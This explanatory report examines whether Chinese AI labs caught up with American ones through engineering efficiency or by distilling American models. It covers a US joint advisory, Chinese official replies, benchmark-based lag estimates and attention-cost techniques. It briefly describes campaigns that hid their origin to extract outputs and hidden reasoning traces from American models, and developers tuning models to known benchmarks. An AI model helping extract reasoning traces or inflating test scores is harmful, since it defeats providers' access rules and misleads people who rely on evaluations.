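# Did Chinese AI labs narrow the gap with American labs through efficiency or through copying?

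## What did the US agencies allege, and what is the efficiency reply?

Large language models power chatbots and coding assistants. The best-known American developers are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (GLM). US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best American chips, so they have less computing power. Their models have still narrowed the gap with American ones, and many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

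Chinese labs may have narrowed the gap with American labs because their engineers learned to get more out of less computing power, or because they took a shortcut and trained their models on the answers of American models, a practice that engineers call distillation.

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that outsiders had distilled their models, Lawfare reported. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House head of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo that accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters revealed in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude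 AI model capabilities*.

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI set out the government's case in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The efficiency reply reached a wide audience five days later, when *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article, quoted analysts who credited Chinese engineering. Both explanations can be partly true, but it is harder to work out how much of the catch-up each can account for.

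### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. To produce an answer, the software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Providers charge per million tokens.

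The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them. Training adjusts these numbers so that the probabilities get better. Training and running a model both take arithmetic, which is called compute. Engineers measure it in single arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in hours of chip time. A developer needs compute to train the model once, then more every time someone uses it.

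Training has three main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. It can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

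In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The arithmetic is the same as in pre-training, but the data set is far smaller and better chosen. People can write the examples, which is slow and expensive in subjects like law or advanced mathematics. Another model can also write them, and this is the main point at which a rival's outputs can enter training.

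In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing code that must pass a set of tests, and a program scores the results. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. Nobody has to write example answers for this stage, but it needs good tasks, a scorer that is hard to game, and a lot of compute, because the model makes many attempts at each task. Developers rely on this stage to produce models that write out long reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. American providers mostly hide the trace from customers, partly because it would be excellent training material for other developers.

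### What distillation is

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese policy essay that attacks the American accusations, traces the method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In their version, the student trains on the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next words. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a teacher might give Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. A web page would show the student only the word Canberra. From the teacher's probabilities, the student also learns that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne. Over many examples, this extra information lets the student learn from less data.

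If the teacher assigns a token probability q and the student assigns it probability p, training lowers the sum of −q × log p over all possible tokens. This sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues also flattened the teacher's probabilities before training the student on them, so that unlikely options had more influence.

This form of distillation needs access to the full list of probabilities, which a lab always has for its own models. Labs use it, or simpler versions, to turn a large, expensive model into a small one that is cheap to run. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as standard practice, and nobody in the dispute objects to it.

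A paying customer of another company's model normally receives only the finished text. To train a student model on it, the customer must send prompts, save the answers, and use the pairs for supervised fine-tuning. In the formula above, q becomes 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others, so each token carries less information than in Hinton's method. But a long answer can contain a complete worked solution or a well-built program, and the student can learn from the order of the steps as well as from the result. According to Fudan University, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for this practice. "Distillation" remains the usual term, and in this dispute it means training on a rival's outputs obtained against the provider's terms.

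Training on another organisation's outputs is common in both the US and China. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early academic models, learned from text generated by GPT models. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early fine-tuning data for its Inkling model, released in July, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Fudan University also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. That example fits less well because Cursor took Kimi K2.5's published weights and trained them further, which is different from training on its outputs.

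The American examples also differ from the alleged Chinese conduct because the American developers had permission. Moonshot publishes K2.5 so that others can build on it. American providers restrict where their customers may be located, and their terms generally forbid using a model's answers to build a competing model. Whether Chinese labs behaved wrongly therefore depends on contracts and access. Permission doesn't affect the separate, technical question of whether the practice explains their progress.

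### What the joint advisory contains

The agencies accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, since at least late 2024. If those figures are right, each exchange averaged roughly a thousand tokens, the length of a substantial answer. The agencies write that the companies gained access through shared subscriptions, resellers and intermediaries that hid who was sending the requests.

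In the advisory, the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in AI research, but they object to its scale, the evasion of access rules, and the role they believe it plays. They write that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also say that companies which distil in this way see "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training a frontier model. They add that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training one of its models is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

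Some of the allegations are specific enough for outsiders to examine. For each company, the agencies list American models it allegedly queried and the skills it sought, such as software engineering or step-by-step reasoning, and for most they give a rough period. They also tie several campaigns to particular Chinese models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* called the company-level detail unusually specific, and it is more specific than Kratsios's April memo, which referred to foreign actors in general. A claim that names an American model, a Chinese model and a date can be shown to be wrong, so it carries some weight even before anyone sees the records behind it.

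The claim that distillation is at the core of the companies' strategy has much less support. The agencies reason that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is central. This infers the effect of distillation from the effort put into it. A company may spend a lot of effort collecting another model's answers and still owe most of its model's ability to its own pre-training and reinforcement learning. The reverse is also possible, since a small set of very good examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Deciding between these cases would require knowing what share of each model's training data came from American models, and how much worse the model would have been without it. Neither can be worked out from the advisory's headline figure of "billions" of tokens, which could mean anything from two billion to several hundred billion, for six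 companies together, over almost two years. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), written in late October, noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's own figures quantified distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

The claim about time and money has a similar weakness. Some saving is plausible, because ready-made answers cost less than hiring experts to write them, but the agencies don't say how many months or dollars. SecureWorld pointed out that they also dispute DeepSeek's published cost figure without offering an independent accounting.

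The US agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web read this as "awareness, not direction". SecureWorld likewise found no direct evidence of state coordination in the agencies' document and treated the phrase as an inference.

The law is also unsettled, and does not yet support the words "theft" and "stealing" that fill much of the public argument. The agencies spell out a breach of the American companies' terms of use. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation as of June. Fudan University observed in May that no clear precedent settles whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

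### How China and the companies replied

Chinese officials responded to the advisory within a day. When asked about it, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's AI development to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and asked the US side to stop making "false allegations", according to the official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), though the transcript does not include this remark. She defended the Chinese industry in general terms and did not address the advisory's specific claims.

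The commerce ministry gave a longer reply in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Osmonbekov credited the word "groundless" to the foreign ministry, but it comes from Xinhua's English report of the commerce ministry's statement, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The commerce ministry said the accusation has no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that model developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that US companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also described the advisory as an attempt to protect an American monopoly in computing power and data, objected to the "broad geographic restrictions" in American user agreements, and promised countermeasures if the United States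 acts against Chinese companies.

The ministry had taken much the same line in July, when American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, translated that statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). In its introduction, the center remarked that the ministry awkwardly combines a flat denial that Chinese companies distilled American models with an argument that distillation is widespread in both countries. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can abstain from a common practice. But the ministry would not need to argue that the practice is common if no distillation had occurred, and the argument is not evidence that none did. The complaint about double standards is a stronger objection to the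 advisory's moral language than to its factual claims.

In the same July statement, the ministry also suggested that the short interval between the releases of American and Chinese frontier models is evidence against distillation. The strength of that argument depends on the exact release dates and on how quickly a lab can incorporate new data into a model.

The companies have said less than their government. None of the six responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web, and the Associated Press (2026) also got no immediate answer from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI. Silence from a company under threat of sanctions proves little either way. But the companies know what went into their models, and they have given no account of their data that anyone could use to check the accusation.

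An essay from Fudan University gave a fuller technical defence than either ministry. It concedes that distillation can serve as a shortcut and that a student model may approach its teacher on specific tasks, but it argues that one company cannot obtain another's internal model design through answers. It credits Chinese labs with their own design advances, including DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which make a model cheaper to run on long texts. The essay is right on this narrow point, because text written by Claude does not reveal Claude's internal design. But a model also needs good training examples, and a lab that develops its own design can still take those from elsewhere. The essay also predicts that the American countermeasures will leave a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data, which in effect concedes that the answers were useful.

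### The efficiency explanation

Osmonbekov presented the agencies' account as one possible explanation, alongside an argument, made mainly by two people, that Chinese labs learned to get more out of limited resources.

Brendan Burke, who covers semiconductors and supply chains at the technology research firm Futurum Group, said that Chinese labs found algorithms that cut the complexity of attention calculations "by an order of magnitude", or roughly tenfold. He said they then got better results because the model concentrates on the most relevant tokens. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the text. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so a text a hundred times as long needs about ten thousand times as many comparisons. The number becomes very large when a model reads a large body of code or reasons over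 many pages. One family of methods for reducing it is sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with a selected few earlier tokens.

Burke also argued that this happened in China because export controls left the labs there with less compute, so they had to look for a method that needed less. He said American labs "initially" put more compute into an inefficient method, which leaves open whether they have since caught up. He called US frontier labs "token hogs" whose systems are designed to explore. His account is believable, since people economise on what they lack, but it is difficult to verify. The leading American labs no longer publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot see how wasteful those designs are.

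Ameya Kanitkar is a cofounder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI. He said that Chinese models, including GLM 5.2 and two recent versions of Kimi, can do about three quarters of the engineering work in the corporate workflows Larridin tracks "reasonably well", and that they cost a fifth as much as the American models. He added that American models are still better at the most complex tasks. His figure is based on Larridin's own clients and its own standard for "reasonably well", so it does not directly apply to other kinds of work.

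Neither man measured what caused the catch-up. Kanitkar's figure describes finished models from a buyer's point of view. A model could do three quarters of the work at a fifth of the price through clever engineering alone or distillation alone, so his data can't separate the two. Burke described a real kind of improvement, but more efficient attention mainly lowers costs, and he didn't estimate how much of the Chinese models' gain in ability comes from it. A direct test would be to train the same model several times, with and without the American models' answers and with and without the new design, and compare the scores. The developers could run such a test on a small scale, but outside analysts can't.

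The Fortune article does not settle the agencies' central claim, which remains unproved, but it shows that informed people find a second explanation credible.

### Three meanings of efficiency

"Efficiency" can refer to several different quantities. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it said that changes to the design and training data had made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That claim is about building a model, while Kanitkar's is about the cost of using one. The table sets out the terms.

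| Term | What it measures | A claim of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | Capability reached per unit of compute spent on training | Moonshot's 2.5-fold improvement for Kimi K3 |
| Running efficiency | Compute or money needed to run a finished model on a given task | Kanitkar's "fifth of the cost"; Burke's cheaper attention |
| Token efficiency | How few tokens a model needs to complete a given task | Burke's description of US labs as "token hogs" |

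A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a lab may spend enormous sums training a large model inefficiently, then distil it into a small one that costs almost nothing to run. Poor token efficiency can also cancel out a low price per token. Fortune gave the price of a million output tokens as $15 for Kimi K3 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable. If K3 needed more than about three and a third times as many output tokens as Fable for the same job, its output would cost more despite the lower rate. Prices are also an imperfect guide to compute, because the seller may add a profit or accept a loss to gain market share.

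Of the three, training efficiency bears most directly on the catch-up because it would let a lab with fewer chips reach a given level of ability. The other two matter less directly, through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each task. A model that uses less compute to run, or writes shorter answers, can make more attempts on the same chips. Burke's argument about attention could apply here, and more efficient attention also saves some compute when a lab trains on long texts.

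Distillation itself makes training more efficient. A student model that learns from a strong teacher's answers needs less compute of its own to reach a given score, but that figure excludes the compute another developer used to train the teacher. The American agencies write that distillation shortens development and lowers its cost, and China's Ministry of Commerce likewise said that it helps models "learn more efficiently". A Chinese model's low training cost is therefore compatible with either efficiency or copying. Telling them apart requires finding how much of the saving comes from a design or training method that would work without any American data.

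### What each party stands to gain

Almost everyone who has spoken in this dispute has a financial or policy interest in the answer. Anthropic asked the US government in June for protection against Alibaba and other Chinese companies, ahead of an expected share listing, and Osmonbekov linked the dispute to how defensible Anthropic's lead would look to investors. Fudan University noted that Anthropic also used its February accusation to argue for controls on chip exports to China. OpenAI and Google likewise sell access to models that cheaper Chinese ones undercut. All three would prefer customers and legislators to believe that the competition depends on their work. But only they can see the traffic on their own systems, so their evidence cannot simply be dismissed. Their moral position is weaker because American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over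 their own training data, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes.

The agencies are not neutral observers either. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, urged companies to act against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", MeriTalk reported, which states a policy of keeping the lead. On the day of the advisory, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to the Associated Press. Talks between the two countries' presidents were due later that month. The agencies may also rely partly on evidence from the companies they are defending. SecureWorld noted that the advisory cites industry disclosures. The advisory's account of how DeepSeek drew out a model's hidden reasoning also closely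 resembles the one in Anthropic's February post, so the two documents should not count as independent evidence on that point.

The accused companies have at least as much at stake. MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January, and by June its shares had more than quadrupled, giving it a market value of about $33.6 billion. According to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), MiniMax and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, are now seeking second listings in mainland China. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May at a valuation above $20 billion, and Fortune listed Alibaba, another accused company, among its backers. A finding that distillation is central to these businesses would hurt their valuations and invite sanctions. The Chinese ministries defend an industry that their government treats as strategic.

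The analysts have smaller interests. Larridin gains business when companies worry about AI costs and compare models, and Futurum sells research on the technology industry. Neither has an obvious stake in whether Chinese labs copied.

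## How far behind the American labs are the Chinese ones?

Estimates of how far Chinese labs trail American ones range from about six weeks to a year, and some analysts give a percentage instead. The estimates differ mainly because analysts use different tests.

### Gaps given as percentages

The best-known estimate of the gap, 2.7%, comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report compares ratings on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top-rated American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. By the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time.

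The percentage means little, because the ratings have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, the gap would go from 2.7% to 8.4% without a single vote changing. Votes also measure which answer people like, and both models can handle many everyday requests. The Stanford survey cites research suggesting that a high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

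The 2.7% gap is also for a model from ByteDance, which is not one of the six companies that the US agencies accused. Neither is Baidu, whose Ernie 5.1 was the top Chinese model in May, when Arena (2026) put the gap at 29 points. Both companies may have trained on American outputs too, but the agencies have not alleged it. In March the best model from an accused company, Z.AI's GLM-5, was 49 points behind Claude.

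*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. These figures appear to come from LiveBench, a set of tests with scored answers. A percentage makes more sense here than on Arena because a test score has a real zero. But the shortfall also shrinks as scores approach full marks, even if both models reduce their mistakes at the same rate. For example, if one model scores 60 and another 50, the shortfall is 17%. If both then halve their mistakes, they score 80 and 75, and the shortfall drops to 6%.

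### Gaps given in months

Measuring the gap in months avoids these problems. The lag is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. Calculating it requires a single scale for models released years apart, which rarely have scores on the same tests.

The research institute Epoch AI built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who took different exams. Each model gets one number for its ability, θ. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, δ, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − δ))), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Epoch then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A good result on a hard benchmark therefore raises a model's estimated ability more than the same result on an easy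 one.

Epoch measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score and counting back to the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American.

Most of the argument in 2026 has been about Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, with a plausible range of about 154 to 158. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, scored 160. K3's score was between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

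On another popular index, the same model looks almost level with the leading American ones. In July the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, which then combined nine evaluations. K3 ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and well ahead of GLM-5.2 (51) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (44). Using this index, scaling01 estimated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

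The mix of tests explains much of the difference. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. K3 was even further behind in cyberattack tests, scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). So a buyer who wants a coding agent and a government worried about cyberattacks could reasonably disagree about how far behind K3 is.

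### The US government's estimate

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning the questions were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which only a few outside parties may have seen. The table gives the results on seven of the nine benchmarks, as percentages.

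| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

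V4 is about level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, as DeepSeek reported, but it is 16 and 17 points behind on the two held-out tests. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had tuned V4 towards well-known benchmarks.

The gap may also be wider on the held-out tests because they are harder, which gives a stronger model more room to pull ahead. Comparing the odds of success is one way to allow for this. GPT-5.5's odds were about 2.7 times V4's on GPQA-Diamond and 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified, but roughly 4.5 times on each held-out test, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. But V4 did at least as badly on the cyber test, which CAISI does not list as held out, so it may be weaker at some kinds of work. Tuning probably explains part of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's, but how much can't be measured from these scores.

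CAISI's method has weaknesses. It weighted the five domains equally, though two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, had only one test each. As a result, the three tests on which V4 did worst carry half the total weight of the nine. CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on V4 and estimated the rest statistically. It also capped the number of tokens a model could use on agent tasks, which may penalise a model that needs more of them. CAISI built one of the tests, PortBench, itself, and outsiders can't inspect it. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is a party to the dispute. Finally, a single ability score hides large differences between domains, such as when a model is near the top in mathematics but far behind in cyber.

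On the other hand, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, a result that favours DeepSeek. The puzzle set comes from an independent foundation and shows the same pattern as PortBench.

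The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar result on long simulated cyberattacks. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older, according to a passage quoted in *On Kimi K3* by the blogger thezvi. Eight months is a credible estimate of V4's lag on that mix of tasks, but it is less useful for Chinese AI in general because Z.AI and Moonshot released stronger models within three months.

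### Why the estimates differ

Estimates from people inside the industry vary as much as the indexes do. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Arena, said in July that Chinese models might be only two to three months behind, down from his earlier estimate of six to nine. In the same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive said six to 12 months. Both remarks come from a Bloomberg report that the Chinese news site 观察者网 summarised in *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026).

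| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Stoica, in 观察者网 | Chinese and other open models, July 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, overall judgement | at least 4, probably 6 |
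| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |

Developers can make a model look better by choosing which test results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None covered cybersecurity or biology, and there was little mathematics.

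Developers can also train for the tests. They can include the questions in the training data or, more subtly, use reinforcement learning on many practice tasks that closely resemble a known benchmark, which raises the score more than general ability. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), by four analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on public benchmarks the analysts selected. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it and largely, they thought, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

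American labs can tune their models in the same way, so tuning makes the two countries' models look falsely equal only if Chinese labs do more of it. CAISI's results suggest that DeepSeek did. The evidence on K3 is mixed. K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks. Moonshot could not have trained K3 on those questions, so tuning can't be the whole reason for its high scores.

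Effort settings also affect benchmark scores, because a reasoning model usually does better when it writes more before answering. Moonshot ran all its K3 benchmarks at maximum effort, and thezvi observes that K3 typically uses many more tokens at that setting than Fable or Sol in similar tests. These scores show K3 at its best, and customers may get worse results at a setting they would pay for. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 and the American models at their highest settings with equal token budgets.

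All these comparisons leave out models that American labs have built but not released to the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, well above K3's score three months later. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, Anthropic had it for 114 days before releasing Fable 5. The gap between the labs is therefore probably larger than the gap between their released models. But long delays aren't new, since GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it in 2023. Unless delays have grown since then, they can't be why the gap appears to have narrowed.

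### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap has narrowed a great deal since 2023, mostly before 2025. On Arena, the American lead was 278 points in May 2023, enough for voters to prefer the American model about 83% of the time. By February 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, the lead was five points, according to the Stanford survey. It had grown to 39 points by March 2026 and was 29 in May.

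The gap on the ECI also shrank and then fluctuated. No Chinese model passed the original GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. In January 2025 R1 scored 139, about three points below OpenAI's o1. An Alibaba model reached 145 by late July, but the best Chinese score was still about 145 in December, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154. K3 then narrowed the gap to 4.5 points in July 2026. The scores are uncertain by at least two or three points, so the small changes mean little, but the stall in late 2025 and the jump in 2026 are too large to dismiss.

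Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the gap has narrowed steadily. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that the time halved with every era. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

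This trend is less certain than it looks. It has only three data points, and the first is for an American open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, so that point doesn't measure Chinese progress. The last depends on which model is taken as the start of the agent era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leading model, which is more capable by then.

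thezvi takes the opposite view, that K3 is roughly what one should have expected. Its preliminary ECI is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The blogger agrees that the lag in months is the shortest yet, but adds that "the months are denser now", because American models improve faster than they used to. Epoch's figures support this. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight ECI points, according to Epoch AI. Eight points in four months is a rate of about 24 a year. The long-run rate since September 2024, Epoch AI found, is 14. A lag that has shrunk in months can therefore still contain as much progress as before.

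Cyber tests show the same thing. The UK institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind before K3, compared with six to ten months a year earlier, and thezvi judges that to be a similar distance in absolute terms.

The gap has therefore narrowed since 2023. Since early 2025 it has narrowed only when measured in months, and by perhaps two or three of them. Efficiency and copying have to explain that gain. They also have to explain the larger fact that Chinese labs improved about as fast as the American labs did, which kept them within about four to eight months of a quickly rising frontier.

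### The gap in December 2026

The best Chinese model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October. Moonshot made it by training K3 further, without repeating the pre-training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Artificial Analysis gives the model a score of 55 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which was three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In April, the best open-weight models were six points behind the leader, GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Recent open weights model launches*).

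Scores can't be compared across these dates, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 in April and 44 in July. K3 scored 57 in July, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* later listed it at 44. Only the gap between models on the same version of the index means much, and even that gap can change when harder tests replace easy ones.

In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By 4 December K3.1 Pro had a score of 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The fall from 55 probably reflects another revision of the index, though the article does not explain it. The gap could have widened because of the new American models, harder tests, or both. The article also cites a newer ranking, the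 Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro reached the level of an unnamed American model within 93 days.

Neither the three-point gap in October nor the 11-to-12-point gap in December is a good guide to the usual gap. A Chinese lab looks closest just after it releases a model, then falls further behind until its next release. The October figure dates from K3.1 Pro's launch, and the December figure from a few weeks after two major American releases.

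## Which techniques let Chinese labs do more with less compute?

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish papers, code and model weights, so outsiders can check a good part of the efficiency explanation. Burke's argument was about attention, and several of the best-known methods do reduce the compute that attention needs. Others use less of the model for each token, use less precise arithmetic, or help the model learn more from the same amount of compute.

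### Why attention becomes expensive on long texts

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token to get a relevance score for each pair. A step called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer uses these weights to mix the earlier tokens' values. In "The committee postponed the vote because it had run out of time", the query for "it" should score highly against the key for "committee".

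The model compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. For 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, that is 8.2 billion. Each layer has several heads, which are sets of queries, keys and values that run side by side, and each head makes all of these comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

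Attention also takes memory, because each new token needs the keys and values of the earlier ones, which the software stores in the KV cache. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the blogger codepointer calculated that an ordinary design with K3's dimensions would store 49,152 bytes per token in every layer. With 93 layers and a million tokens, that is about 4.6 terabytes for a single conversation, which would fill nearly 60 of the 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek uses. The chips also have to read the cache again for each new token, so a large cache slows the model down.

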